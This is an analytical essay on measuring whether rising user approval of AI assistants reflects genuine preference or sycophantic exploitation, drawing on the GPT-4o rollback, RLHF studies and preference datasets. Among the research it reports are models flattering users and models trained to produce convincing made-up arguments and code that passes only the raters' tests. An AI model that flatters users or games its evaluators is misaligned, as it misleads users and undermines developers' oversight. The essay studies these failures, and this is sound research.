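Suppose the company in the running example runs a perfect test, with enormous groups, a rating from every user and no technical faults. The measured change is +6 points under both explanations, although the change in considered approval is +6 under the preference explanation and −6 under the exploitation explanation. This happens because the test varies the answer but leaves the user's information at $s_0$. Learning about $s^*$ requires varying the information too, for instance by telling a random half of the users what an answer left out before they rate it.

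The result is also only an average. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: association (what tends to go with what), intervention (what happens if somebody changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case had things been different). An A/B test measures the effect of an intervention, but it cannot show what a given user would have said about the version they didn't get. A gain of six approvals per 100 users could mean that six people moved from disapproval to approval and nobody moved the other way. It could also mean that 30 people moved to approval and 24 moved to disapproval, which a developer would presumably view differently.

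A longer A/B test can capture some of what users would have said if better informed, because they learn some things on their own, for example by cooking a recipe before rating it. But if the assistant tells a man that a family quarrel is entirely his sister's fault, he may never come across the evidence against this, especially if he stops speaking to her as a result, and he could go on approving of the answer for years.

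### Would an instrumental variable help?

Fokoué proposes a statistical remedy for reward models that mistake length, bullet points or a confident tone for quality. An *instrumental variable* is something that shifts the treatment under study as a lottery would, and that affects the outcome only through that treatment. For an instrument *Z*, a treatment *D* and an outcome *Y*, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{IV}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(Z, Y)}{\text{Cov}(Z, D)}$$

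If *Z* is a coin flip, this is the difference *Z* makes to the outcome divided by the difference it makes to the treatment. Suppose that in a random half of conversations a developer adds a hidden instruction to praise the user. The instruction makes 30 more of every 100 answers flattering, and approval is 76% with it and 70% without. If the instruction affects approval only by making answers flattering, and never makes an answer less flattering, flattery raised approval by 6/30, or 20 percentage points, among the answers the instruction changed.

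This is useful to know because a typical update changes many things at once, and an ordinary A/B test of the whole update can't separate the effect of flattery from that of, say, a better memory. But *Y* here is approval at $s_0$, so the estimate is +20 points in both worlds of the running example. If the outcome were considered approval, the estimate would be +20 points under the preference explanation and −20 under the exploitation explanation.

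Fokoué avoids this difficulty in theory by defining *Y* as the user's true preference. The formula would then estimate the right effect, but feedback logs don't record true preference. An instrument can deal with hidden reasons why some users get one kind of answer and others get another, but it can't turn the recorded outcome into the user's true preference. Double machine learning, another of the paper's methods, adjusts for a large number of recorded confounders but has the same limit.

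The instrument that Fokoué suggests, randomly assigned response templates that constrain an answer's format independently of its content, also looks unsuitable. If users like bullet points, a template with bullet points raises their approval through a surface feature, which a valid instrument must not do. And if the template leaves the content alone, it barely changes the content's quality, so the denominator is close to zero when *D* is quality. The hidden instruction to praise has a milder form of the first problem, since it might also make answers longer or warmer.

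### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a favourable A/B test that the company later decided it had misread. OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into a ChatGPT update. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, so the thumbs data were probably one cause among several. The company had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

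Before the launch, the new model generally did well on offline evaluations, which test a model's responses to fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

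Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

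The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT's most vocal users immediately complained that it was giving them unearned praise. When somebody asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that the restored version was itself one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic.

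OpenAI does not dispute that the A/B test measured a rise in $A(y, s_0)$. It complained that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. It changed its reading because of other information: two days of early usage and feedback from a far larger public, the testers' comments, which it now took more seriously, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

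The case is strong evidence that approval can rise in a test while the developer, on a closer look, judges the answers to be worse. It is weaker evidence of what the test users would have preferred on reflection. The users who complained in public were not a random sample of the test users, and OpenAI did not report asking the test users later whether they stood by their ratings. The complainers may also have been better informed. Anyone who had seen ChatGPT praise the cereal cafe had reason to discount its praise for their own idea, whereas a test user who had seen only their own compliment had nothing to compare it to. If that is why opinion turned, the public reaction was a rough, unplanned indication of what the test users would have said if better informed.

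Some users still wanted GPT-4o long after its flattery became notorious. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025, a strong backlash led the company to quickly restore it for paying subscribers. OpenAI finally retired it in February 2026. This favours the preference explanation for at least part of the audience, because many of these users must have heard the criticism. But a user can know that a model tends to flatter without knowing what was wrong with a particular answer.

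After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help where users later find out whether an answer was right, as they do with recipes. It is less clear that it would have stopped this launch, because HH did well on whether users came back day after day, which is already a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### What OpenAI has measured since

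In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was improving how it measured usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". The sycophancy figures that it published that month are of a different kind, because they describe the answers and not the users' satisfaction with them. As OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains, the company took conversations representative of real use, gave the model's responses a score for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal in training. It then compared the new models with GPT-4o:

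| Measurement | GPT-4o | Main GPT-5 model | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed test prompts (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Prevalence in real traffic, free users | baseline | 69% lower | |
| Prevalence in real traffic, paying users | baseline | 75% lower | |

The figures for real traffic come from a random sample of responses in early A/B tests, so they don't depend on which users click a thumb. A count of this kind would have filled the gap in the tests of April 2025. But OpenAI trained the models to score low on sycophancy, so a low score afterwards is partly a sign that the training worked as intended. The relative falls also don't show how common sycophantic answers were to begin with. Finally, the score is a property of *y*, whereas the dispute is about $A(y, s^*)$. Whoever designs the score has to decide how much praise a situation warrants,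 and some users might, on reflection, want more than the designer allows.

That objection has less force in conversations about delusions or suicide, where few people would defend an assistant that went along with the user. OpenAI has measured these conversations separately, and estimated that a later update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards for difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. Outside researchers have also found improvements. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes a study involving City University of New York and King's College London, in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and work by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

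Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides sycophancy, so it is hard to know what users were missing. Even if they missed the flattery, both explanations predict their disappointment, because people who had valued the warmth would miss it and so would people whom the praise had misled.

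## How can approval be checked when a question has no agreed right answer?

Some questions have answers that can be checked without relying on anyone's approval. If a user asks what notice period a contract requires and the assistant gets it wrong, anyone can find the mistake by reading the contract. The developer can reasonably assume that the user would withdraw a thumbs-up after learning of it. Researchers call a standard like the contract *ground truth*. With ground truth, a developer can estimate *f*, the rate of mistaken approval (or false-positive rate), by measuring the share of wrong answers that users approve.

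### Approval against an answer key

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the false-positive rate for small models of that period before and after training on human feedback. In a reading task, the model saw a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined the right answers beforehand. In a programming task, the model wrote Python code, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

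For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against one of two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced each answer.

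| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain its figures. The raters didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. After training, the reading model's made-up evidence became more convincing, and its answers contradicted themselves less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests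 that raters thought of. Here *f* rose by 18 to 24 points, and in the running example a rise of 20 points was enough to cancel the whole gain in approval.

However, the setup has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories to under 500 tokens during training. By their estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. The reward model received none of the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and its reward could only favour arguments that sounded right.

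Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with complete stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. Wen's team told them that limited information was an intended part of the design, since human judges often lack the full text too. Chandna's team replies that Wen's paper never mentions this.

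I think the critics are right about the main claim. The people in the study did approve of more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that training can raise *f* when the reward can't detect errors. But it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training does so. The flawed setup also resembles some ordinary conversations. When a man asks about a quarrel with his sister, for example, neither he nor the assistant has heard her side, but he still rates the reply.

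### What advice, taste, comfort and self-assessment lack

To compute a false-positive rate, researchers need a set of answers that they know to be wrong. For many requests nobody can assemble one.

Suppose a user asks whether to leave her job and retrain as a nurse. She will live through only one of the two outcomes, and someone with the same facts might choose differently because he cares more about security. If she asks for a poem she will like, the only fact to check is whether she likes it. If she has just lost her father and wants comfort, a good reply may not contain any claim that could be true or false. When users ask for an assessment of their own work, part of the answer may be widely agreed and part may depend on their goals. Most literary agents might agree that the middle third of a user's novel drags, but whether he should send it out now also depends on what he wants from sending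 it.

In Wen's experiment, the answer key also showed when a rater's approval was a mistake by the rater's own standard, because the researchers had asked and paid raters to identify correct answers. Ordinary users have no such fixed aim. A grieving user, for example, may not care that the assistant got the name of a hymn wrong, so even a proven error doesn't always show that she would withdraw her approval.

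### Borrowing other people's verdicts

One substitute for an agreed answer is a crowd's verdict. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses 2,000 posts in which the community blamed the poster, and counts an assistant as sycophantic if it says the poster was not in the wrong. This assumes that the crowd is right. Treating the verdict as evidence of the poster's considered preference also assumes that the poster would agree with it after reflection. Yet readers know only what the poster told them, and those who choose to vote may not share the poster's values.

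Researchers can partly avoid the first assumption by testing for consistency. They take a post, retell the same conflict from the other person's side, and ask the assistant for a verdict on each version. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that an assistant with no special instructions absolved both sides in 392 of 1,591 pairs, or about 25%. A mildly sycophantic persona did so in 41% of pairs and an "objective" one in 19%. Researchers can see that the verdict followed the storyteller without knowing who was at fault. But absolving both sides can be correct, since some quarrels are misunderstandings in which neither did wrong, and an assistant that blamed everybody would get a perfect score. Like OpenAI's sycophancy scores, the test measures the assistant's behaviour, not what users would approve of on reflection.

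Expert panels have more knowledge and time than a crowd, but their agreement is good evidence of correctness only if they reached it separately, not through shared training or discussion. Even then, a panel of literary agents couldn't judge how much a novelist needed encouragement.

A third option is to label the user's claim instead of judging the whole answer. Cruder measures skip this step. On one of its datasets, *SyPS* (2026) counts any agreement with a user's assumption-laden statement as sycophantic, which makes sense only if all those statements deserve disagreement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that agreement is sycophantic only if the assistant also shifted towards a cue from the user and the answer became worse as a result.

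*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes agreeing with a claim from acknowledging a feeling. In its example, a team leader is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects that he did it on purpose. An assistant can acknowledge the anger and still explain that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. Measures that penalise both agreement and acknowledgement push developers towards cold assistants, and models did become colder when the researchers told them to put accuracy first. Researchers checking for exploitation should therefore not count a user's approval of kindness as approval of an error.

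### Meta's test of preference data

The most detailed use of such labels comes from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a language-model grader that judges an answer in two steps.

The grader first labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid (the Great Wall is visible from space), unsupported (turmeric cures arthritis), contested (remote work is more productive), religious or value-based, or unverifiable (my boss yelled at me today). It also notes how open the user seems to correction and how much harm a misplaced agreement or challenge could do. It then scores the answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Fixed rules combine these judgments with the score to decide whether the agreement was inappropriate. For example, if a user asks how vaccines cause autism,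 an answer that calls the science "complex and still debated" counts as implicit validation of an invalid claim, even though it never says yes.

The researchers checked the grader against two groups of people. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The grader matched their majority on 275, or 91.97%. Five people with experience of interpreting behaviour policies for AI systems then agreed on labels for another 99 answers, and the grader matched 92 of them, or 92.9%. In all 24 mismatches in the larger set, the grader called an answer inappropriate and the human majority did not, so the absolute rates of inappropriate answers it reports are probably too high. Because both groups conferred, these percentages don't show how well the grader would match someone judging alone.

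Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to 41,783 examples from three human preference datasets. In Chatbot Arena, people voted on answers to their own questions. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if the request were theirs. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time. The main measure, a margin, is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

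| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Margin for agreeable answers** | **+10.6%** | **+8.6%** | **+1.5%** |
| Margin for inappropriate agreement | +2.3% | +2.0% | +0.1% |
| Margin for inappropriate pushback | −2.5% | −4.1% | −0.7% |

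Agreeable answers have an advantage in all three, but much of it disappears when only inappropriate agreement is counted. In Chatbot Arena, voters' dislike of unwarranted correction affected votes more than any liking for unwarranted agreement did.

### When agreeing is simply being right

A preference for agreement is often a preference for a correct answer, because users are often right. Imagine a voter who cares only about correctness and always picks the right answer. Each vote is between an answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. If users are right in a share *v* of cases, the agreeing answer wins *v* of the votes and loses 1 − *v*, so its margin is

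$$v - (1 - v) = 2v - 1$$

If users are right 55% of the time, the margin is +10 points, even though this voter has no preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found about the same margin in HH-RLHF, but the match is partly a coincidence because real comparisons include ties and real voters make mistakes. The example still shows that a positive overall margin is not evidence of a preference for flattery.

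Votes on valid claims can't separate the explanations either, because someone who wants agreement and someone who wants accuracy would vote the same way. Their votes would differ when the user's claim is wrong.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
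| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, a wider margin than on valid factual claims. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

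That seems right, but the last row is less reassuring than it might look. If voters reliably punished agreement with invalid claims, the margin would be strongly negative, but no dataset shows this. The published margins cover every group with more than 100 comparisons. In a group barely that large, with half the comparisons tied, the standard error would be about seven points, so the true margins behind −2.3 and +3.4 may both be zero. The +23.4 would still be clearly above zero with an error that large.

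The user's attitude also matters. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, the margin was −3.5%. People who ask for criticism apparently don't vote against responses that provide it.

### Whose values are in the labels?

A labeller who calls a moral claim "invalid" may only be disagreeing with it. If so, the finding that voters preferred agreement with "invalid" moral claims means little more than that voters and labellers have different morals. A developer who treated those votes as proof of exploitation would be presenting a disagreement about values as evidence that users were mistaken. The grader also has to decide which of users' beliefs about themselves are "distorted" and how bluntly an assistant should correct them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their English-language materials reflect particular norms of directness.

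Disagreement among automated judges makes this worry harder to dismiss. Among the Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF answers that all three of Meta's graders judged, the share flagged as inappropriate agreement ranged from 30.6% to 42.1%, depending on the grader. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports a wider gap, with one judge calling 6.67% of a set of answers sycophantic and another calling 35.30% of the same set sycophantic. The gap seems to come largely from how judges treat hedging. One judge may accept an answer that doesn't endorse a false premise, while another may count the failure to refute it as partial agreement. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) finds that judges of tutoring conversations disagree most when empathy, hedging, partial concession and correction occur together, as they do in much good advice.

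There are three replies, of unequal strength.

Meta's scheme has separate labels for claims that rest on faith or values and for contested claims, so the grader doesn't have to call every moral claim valid or invalid. The grader also presumes that a claim about someone's private experience has some basis in reality unless specific features suggest otherwise. These rules remove many of the worst cases but can't remove them all, because someone still has to decide which claims count as contested.

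Some disagreements between judges come from plain errors. One model answered a question about camels by explaining that their humps store fat, although many people believe they store water. A judge marked the answer as both correct and sycophantic. Better judges would fix such errors without anyone having to settle a question of values.

A judge's bias matters less when it compares answers, because a judge that is too strict will usually be too strict about both answers in a pair, so much of the bias cancels. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other graders, every overall margin stayed positive, and Community Alignment's remained the smallest. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* found that judges disagreed about how much sycophancy there was but mostly agreed about how it changed from one condition to another.

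The labels are fairly trustworthy for facts and comparisons, but they don't establish what a voter would prefer on reflection. One example in Meta's materials is a tenant whose daughter fell ill after the landlord ignored black mold, and who plans to post fake reviews from several accounts. If somebody explained the legal risk, he might drop the plan and stop liking an assistant that endorsed it. Or he might fully understand the risk and still want an ally. The label would be the same in either case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their scoring does not extend to questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference answer. It can still find the checkable claims inside such questions, such as a false statistic in a college essay, and test approval there.

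### How training enlarges a small bias

Even a margin of a few points can matter, because training does not copy voters' preferences in proportion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training makes agreement with false beliefs more common.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where *r* is its score from the reward model and *β* measures how hard the developer optimises. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If *p* is the share of agreeing answers before training and *p′* the share afterwards, their result amounts to

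$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose an agreeing answer beats a correcting one in 55% of votes, whichever two are compared. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, agreeing answers then score about 0.2 points higher than correcting ones, and each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreement by 55/45.

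| Agreeing answers before training | *β* = 1 | *β* = 5 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |
| 20% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |

Although voters split 55 to 45 in every cell, training can raise the rate at which a model agrees with the false belief from one time in five to two times in three. The increase in percentage points is much smaller for a model that hardly ever agreed before training, because there are few such answers to reinforce.

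The overall share of votes doesn't always show whether training will make agreement more or less common. If nine in ten correcting answers are dull and lose to agreement 60 to 40, while the tenth is excellent and wins 99 to 1, agreement gets 54% of the votes. But the score depends on log-odds, so agreement's one heavy loss outweighs its nine narrow wins. Correcting answers therefore have the higher average score, and training makes agreement rarer.

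Extreme scores can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score −0.1 and the other, which is exceptionally flattering, scores 3. With *β* at 0.5, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.8%. With *β* at 3, it rises to about 95%, and nearly all of it comes from the exceptionally flattering answer. A developer who saw no harm from light training could therefore find that heavier training on the same scores greatly increases agreement.

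Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the error scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where endorsing the error had scored higher and fell on the rest, which were the majority.

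Meta's researchers saw a bias grow during training, although automated judges, not users, supplied the scores. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model under a judge that emphasised that value and another under a judge that favoured its opposite. The average gap in inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. Because the researchers had picked the values for this tendency, the result shows that the mechanism works but not how common it is. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

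Feedback from ordinary use may contain more of this bias than feedback from hired annotators. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person shares any misconception in the prompt. Users of an assistant nearly always rate answers to their own questions. The +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena is consistent with the conjecture, but it is weak support because the datasets differ in so many ways.

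The formulas hold whether or not agreement is bad. If users prefer warmth on reflection, training will enlarge a small preference for warmth in the same way, and the developer should be pleased. Amplification therefore makes it more important to know whether users would endorse a preference on reflection, but it doesn't help to find out. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop agreement with false beliefs from growing. It subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief, so a developer can apply it only by knowing which of the users' beliefs are false.

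## Could approval have risen because different people are giving the ratings?

In the running example, the same 100 people rate answers to the same 100 requests before and after the update. In real logs, users arrive and leave from one month to the next, people bring different requests, and different people choose to give ratings. Any of these changes can raise approval even if nobody likes the assistant more than before.

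Suppose the ratings come from two kinds of user. Advice seekers, who ask about their health, families and plans, approve of 85% of the answers they rate. Professional users, who want help with code and documents, approve of 60%. Neither group's approval rate changes after the update, but the advice seekers' share of the ratings rises from 40% to 64%.

| | Share of ratings before | Share of ratings after | Approval, before and after |
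|---|---|---|---|
| Advice seekers | 40% | 64% | 85% |
| Professional users | 60% | 36% | 60% |

Overall approval was 0.40 × 85% + 0.60 × 60% = 70%, and is now 0.64 × 85% + 0.36 × 60% = 76%. The whole six-point rise comes from a *composition change*, a shift in which users or which kinds of request make up the ratings. Neither group's approval rate has changed.

### Splitting a rise into two parts

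Let $w_g$ be group *g*'s share of the ratings and $a_g$ its approval rate, with a prime for the values after the update. Any change in average approval then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta A = \underbrace{\sum_g (w_g' - w_g)\,\frac{a_g + a_g'}{2}}_{\text{composition}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{w_g + w_g'}{2}\,(a_g' - a_g)}_{\text{change within groups}}$$

With two groups, the composition part is the change in one group's share multiplied by the average gap between the two groups' approval rates. In the example, that is 0.24 × 25 points, or six points, and the within-group part is zero.

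The two parts can also have opposite signs. Suppose the update makes the answers worse, so that approval falls from 85% to 82% among advice seekers and from 60% to 57% among professionals. If advice seekers' share of the ratings grows to 76%, overall approval still comes to 76%. The composition part is +9 points and the within-group part is −3, so a developer who looks only at the total would keep an update that both groups like less.

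A change in who gives the ratings accounts for the rise in the log, but it doesn't show how many approvals raters would stand by on reflection. For example, 20 of every 100 ratings from advice seekers might be approvals they would withdraw if they knew more, compared with 5 of every 100 from professionals. The shift in the mix would then raise these mistaken approvals from 11% to 14.6% of all ratings, with no change in how the assistant treats anyone.

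### Users, requests and clicks

A group's share of the ratings depends on how much it uses the assistant and how often it rates. If $u_g$ is the group's share of all answers and $\rho_g$ the fraction of those answers that it rates, then

$$w_g = \frac{u_g\,\rho_g}{\sum_h u_h\,\rho_h}$$

Advice seekers could therefore reach 64% of the ratings in different ways. Many new users might sign up for advice. Existing users might start asking for advice too, such as a lawyer who used to ask about contracts and now also asks about her marriage. Or users and requests might stay the same while advice seekers become about 2.7 times as likely as professionals to rate a response.

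A company can check much of this, because it has records of the unrated conversations too. It can count how many people asked for advice and how often they rated. A short A/B test also helps, since random assignment gives both versions similar users and requests, but it doesn't give them the same raters, because each version can affect who chooses to leave a rating.

Sometimes the update itself changes who gives ratings. If a warmer assistant draws in people with personal problems, a developer who adjusts for the type of request removes part of the update's effect from the comparison. That adjustment may be right for judging whether a given person got a better answer, but wrong for judging how the product as a whole has changed.

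### How much has ChatGPT's mix changed?

The changes are large. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Messages unrelated to work | 53% (June 2024) | 73% (June 2025) |
| Writing | 36% (July 2024) | 24% (a year later) |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
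| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Making or analysing images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |
| Active users with typically masculine names | about 80% (first months after launch) | 48% (June 2025) |

The last row leaves out names that the researchers couldn't classify. The mix of users also affects the mix of requests. Users with typically masculine names were relatively more likely to ask for technical help or images, while users with typically feminine names were relatively more likely to ask for help with writing or practical guidance.

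The shift has continued, according to OpenAI Signals, OpenAI's monthly data series. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests in that series. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that writing made up 34.1% of messages in July 2024 but only 21.4% by September 2026. By then, practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, was the largest category at 28.1%. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. It also reports that people who had used ChatGPT for six months were trying twice as many different tasks.

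Could shifts of this size produce a six-point rise in approval? Chatterji's team also estimated satisfaction, using a model to classify the user's next message as pleased or displeased. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Their share of the interactions the model could classify therefore rose from about 75% to just over 80%, close to the rise in the running example.

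The ratio of good to bad ratings varied widely by topic. For self-expression (chitchat, personal reflection and role play), it was above seven, or about 88% good. It was 2.7 (about 73%) for technical help and 1.7 (about 63%) for images and other media. So the 25-point gap in the example is realistic only between the most and least satisfying topics.

A rough calculation, which assumes that users show their feelings equally often in every topic, suggests that the topic mix explains a minor part of ChatGPT's rise. The decline of technical help added about a third of a point, and the growth of images and other media took away about three quarters of a point. Information seeking grew by ten points, mostly replacing writing, but this could have added two points only if information seekers were 20 points more satisfied than writers, a wider gap than the one between self-expression and technical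 help. Self-expression probably grew too, but it accounts for only a few points of traffic, so it can't have added much more than half a point. Most of the rise must have come from changes within these broad topics, which could mean better answers, more flattering ones or a different mix of people inside each topic.

The satisfaction figures are not very reliable. Agreement between the model's judgments and those of human annotators was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.20. They saw the user's messages but not the assistant's answers, so they had to guess the user's mood from one side of the conversation.

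The example also exaggerates the growth of advice. OpenAI said in 2025 that personal advice had become more common, but practical guidance stayed near 29% of messages throughout the period Chatterji and colleagues studied, and only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. A changing mix of users and requests can plausibly move average approval by a point or two over a year or two, but a six-point effect needs both a very large shift in the mix and a very large gap in approval. Users and their requests can hardly change that much in the few days a company spends testing an update, although users' rating habits can.

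### What do silent users think?

Users rarely give ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied an assistant for programmers inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 users and the assistant exchanged about 36,000 turns, and the users rated around 200 of them, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, roughly 2% of the total.

With so few ratings, the log by itself says next to nothing about average approval across all users. Suppose that users rate 1% of turns and that 76% of those ratings are positive. The positive ratings cover 0.76% of all turns. If every silent user disapproved, true approval would be 0.76%, and if every silent user approved, it would be 99.76%. In general, with a fraction *ρ* rated and a share *R* of the ratings positive, true approval *A* lies somewhere in

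$$\rho R \;\le\; A \;\le\; \rho R + (1-\rho)$$

The width of this range is 1 − *ρ*, the share of turns with no rating. More traffic doesn't narrow it. The range would shrink to six points only if users rated 94% of turns.

Nobody believes the extremes, but less dramatic errors are easy to produce. Let *k* be how likely a displeased user is to rate, relative to a pleased one. The odds of true approval are then *k* times the odds in the log:

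$$\frac{A}{1-A} = k\cdot\frac{R}{1-R}$$

| Displeased users rate … | True approval when the log shows 76% |
|---|---|
| a quarter as often as pleased users | 44% |
| half as often | 61% |
| equally often | 76% |
| 2.5 times as often | 89% |

Logged approval can rise because satisfied users become more likely to rate, even if no one's opinion of the answers changes. Suppose that 70% of users approve both before and after an update, and that everyone initially rates 1% of the time. The new version ends its answers on a friendlier note, and satisfied users now rate 1.36% of the time, while dissatisfied users still rate 1% of the time. Logged approval rises from 70% to 76%. An A/B test wouldn't remove this effect, because the new version causes it.

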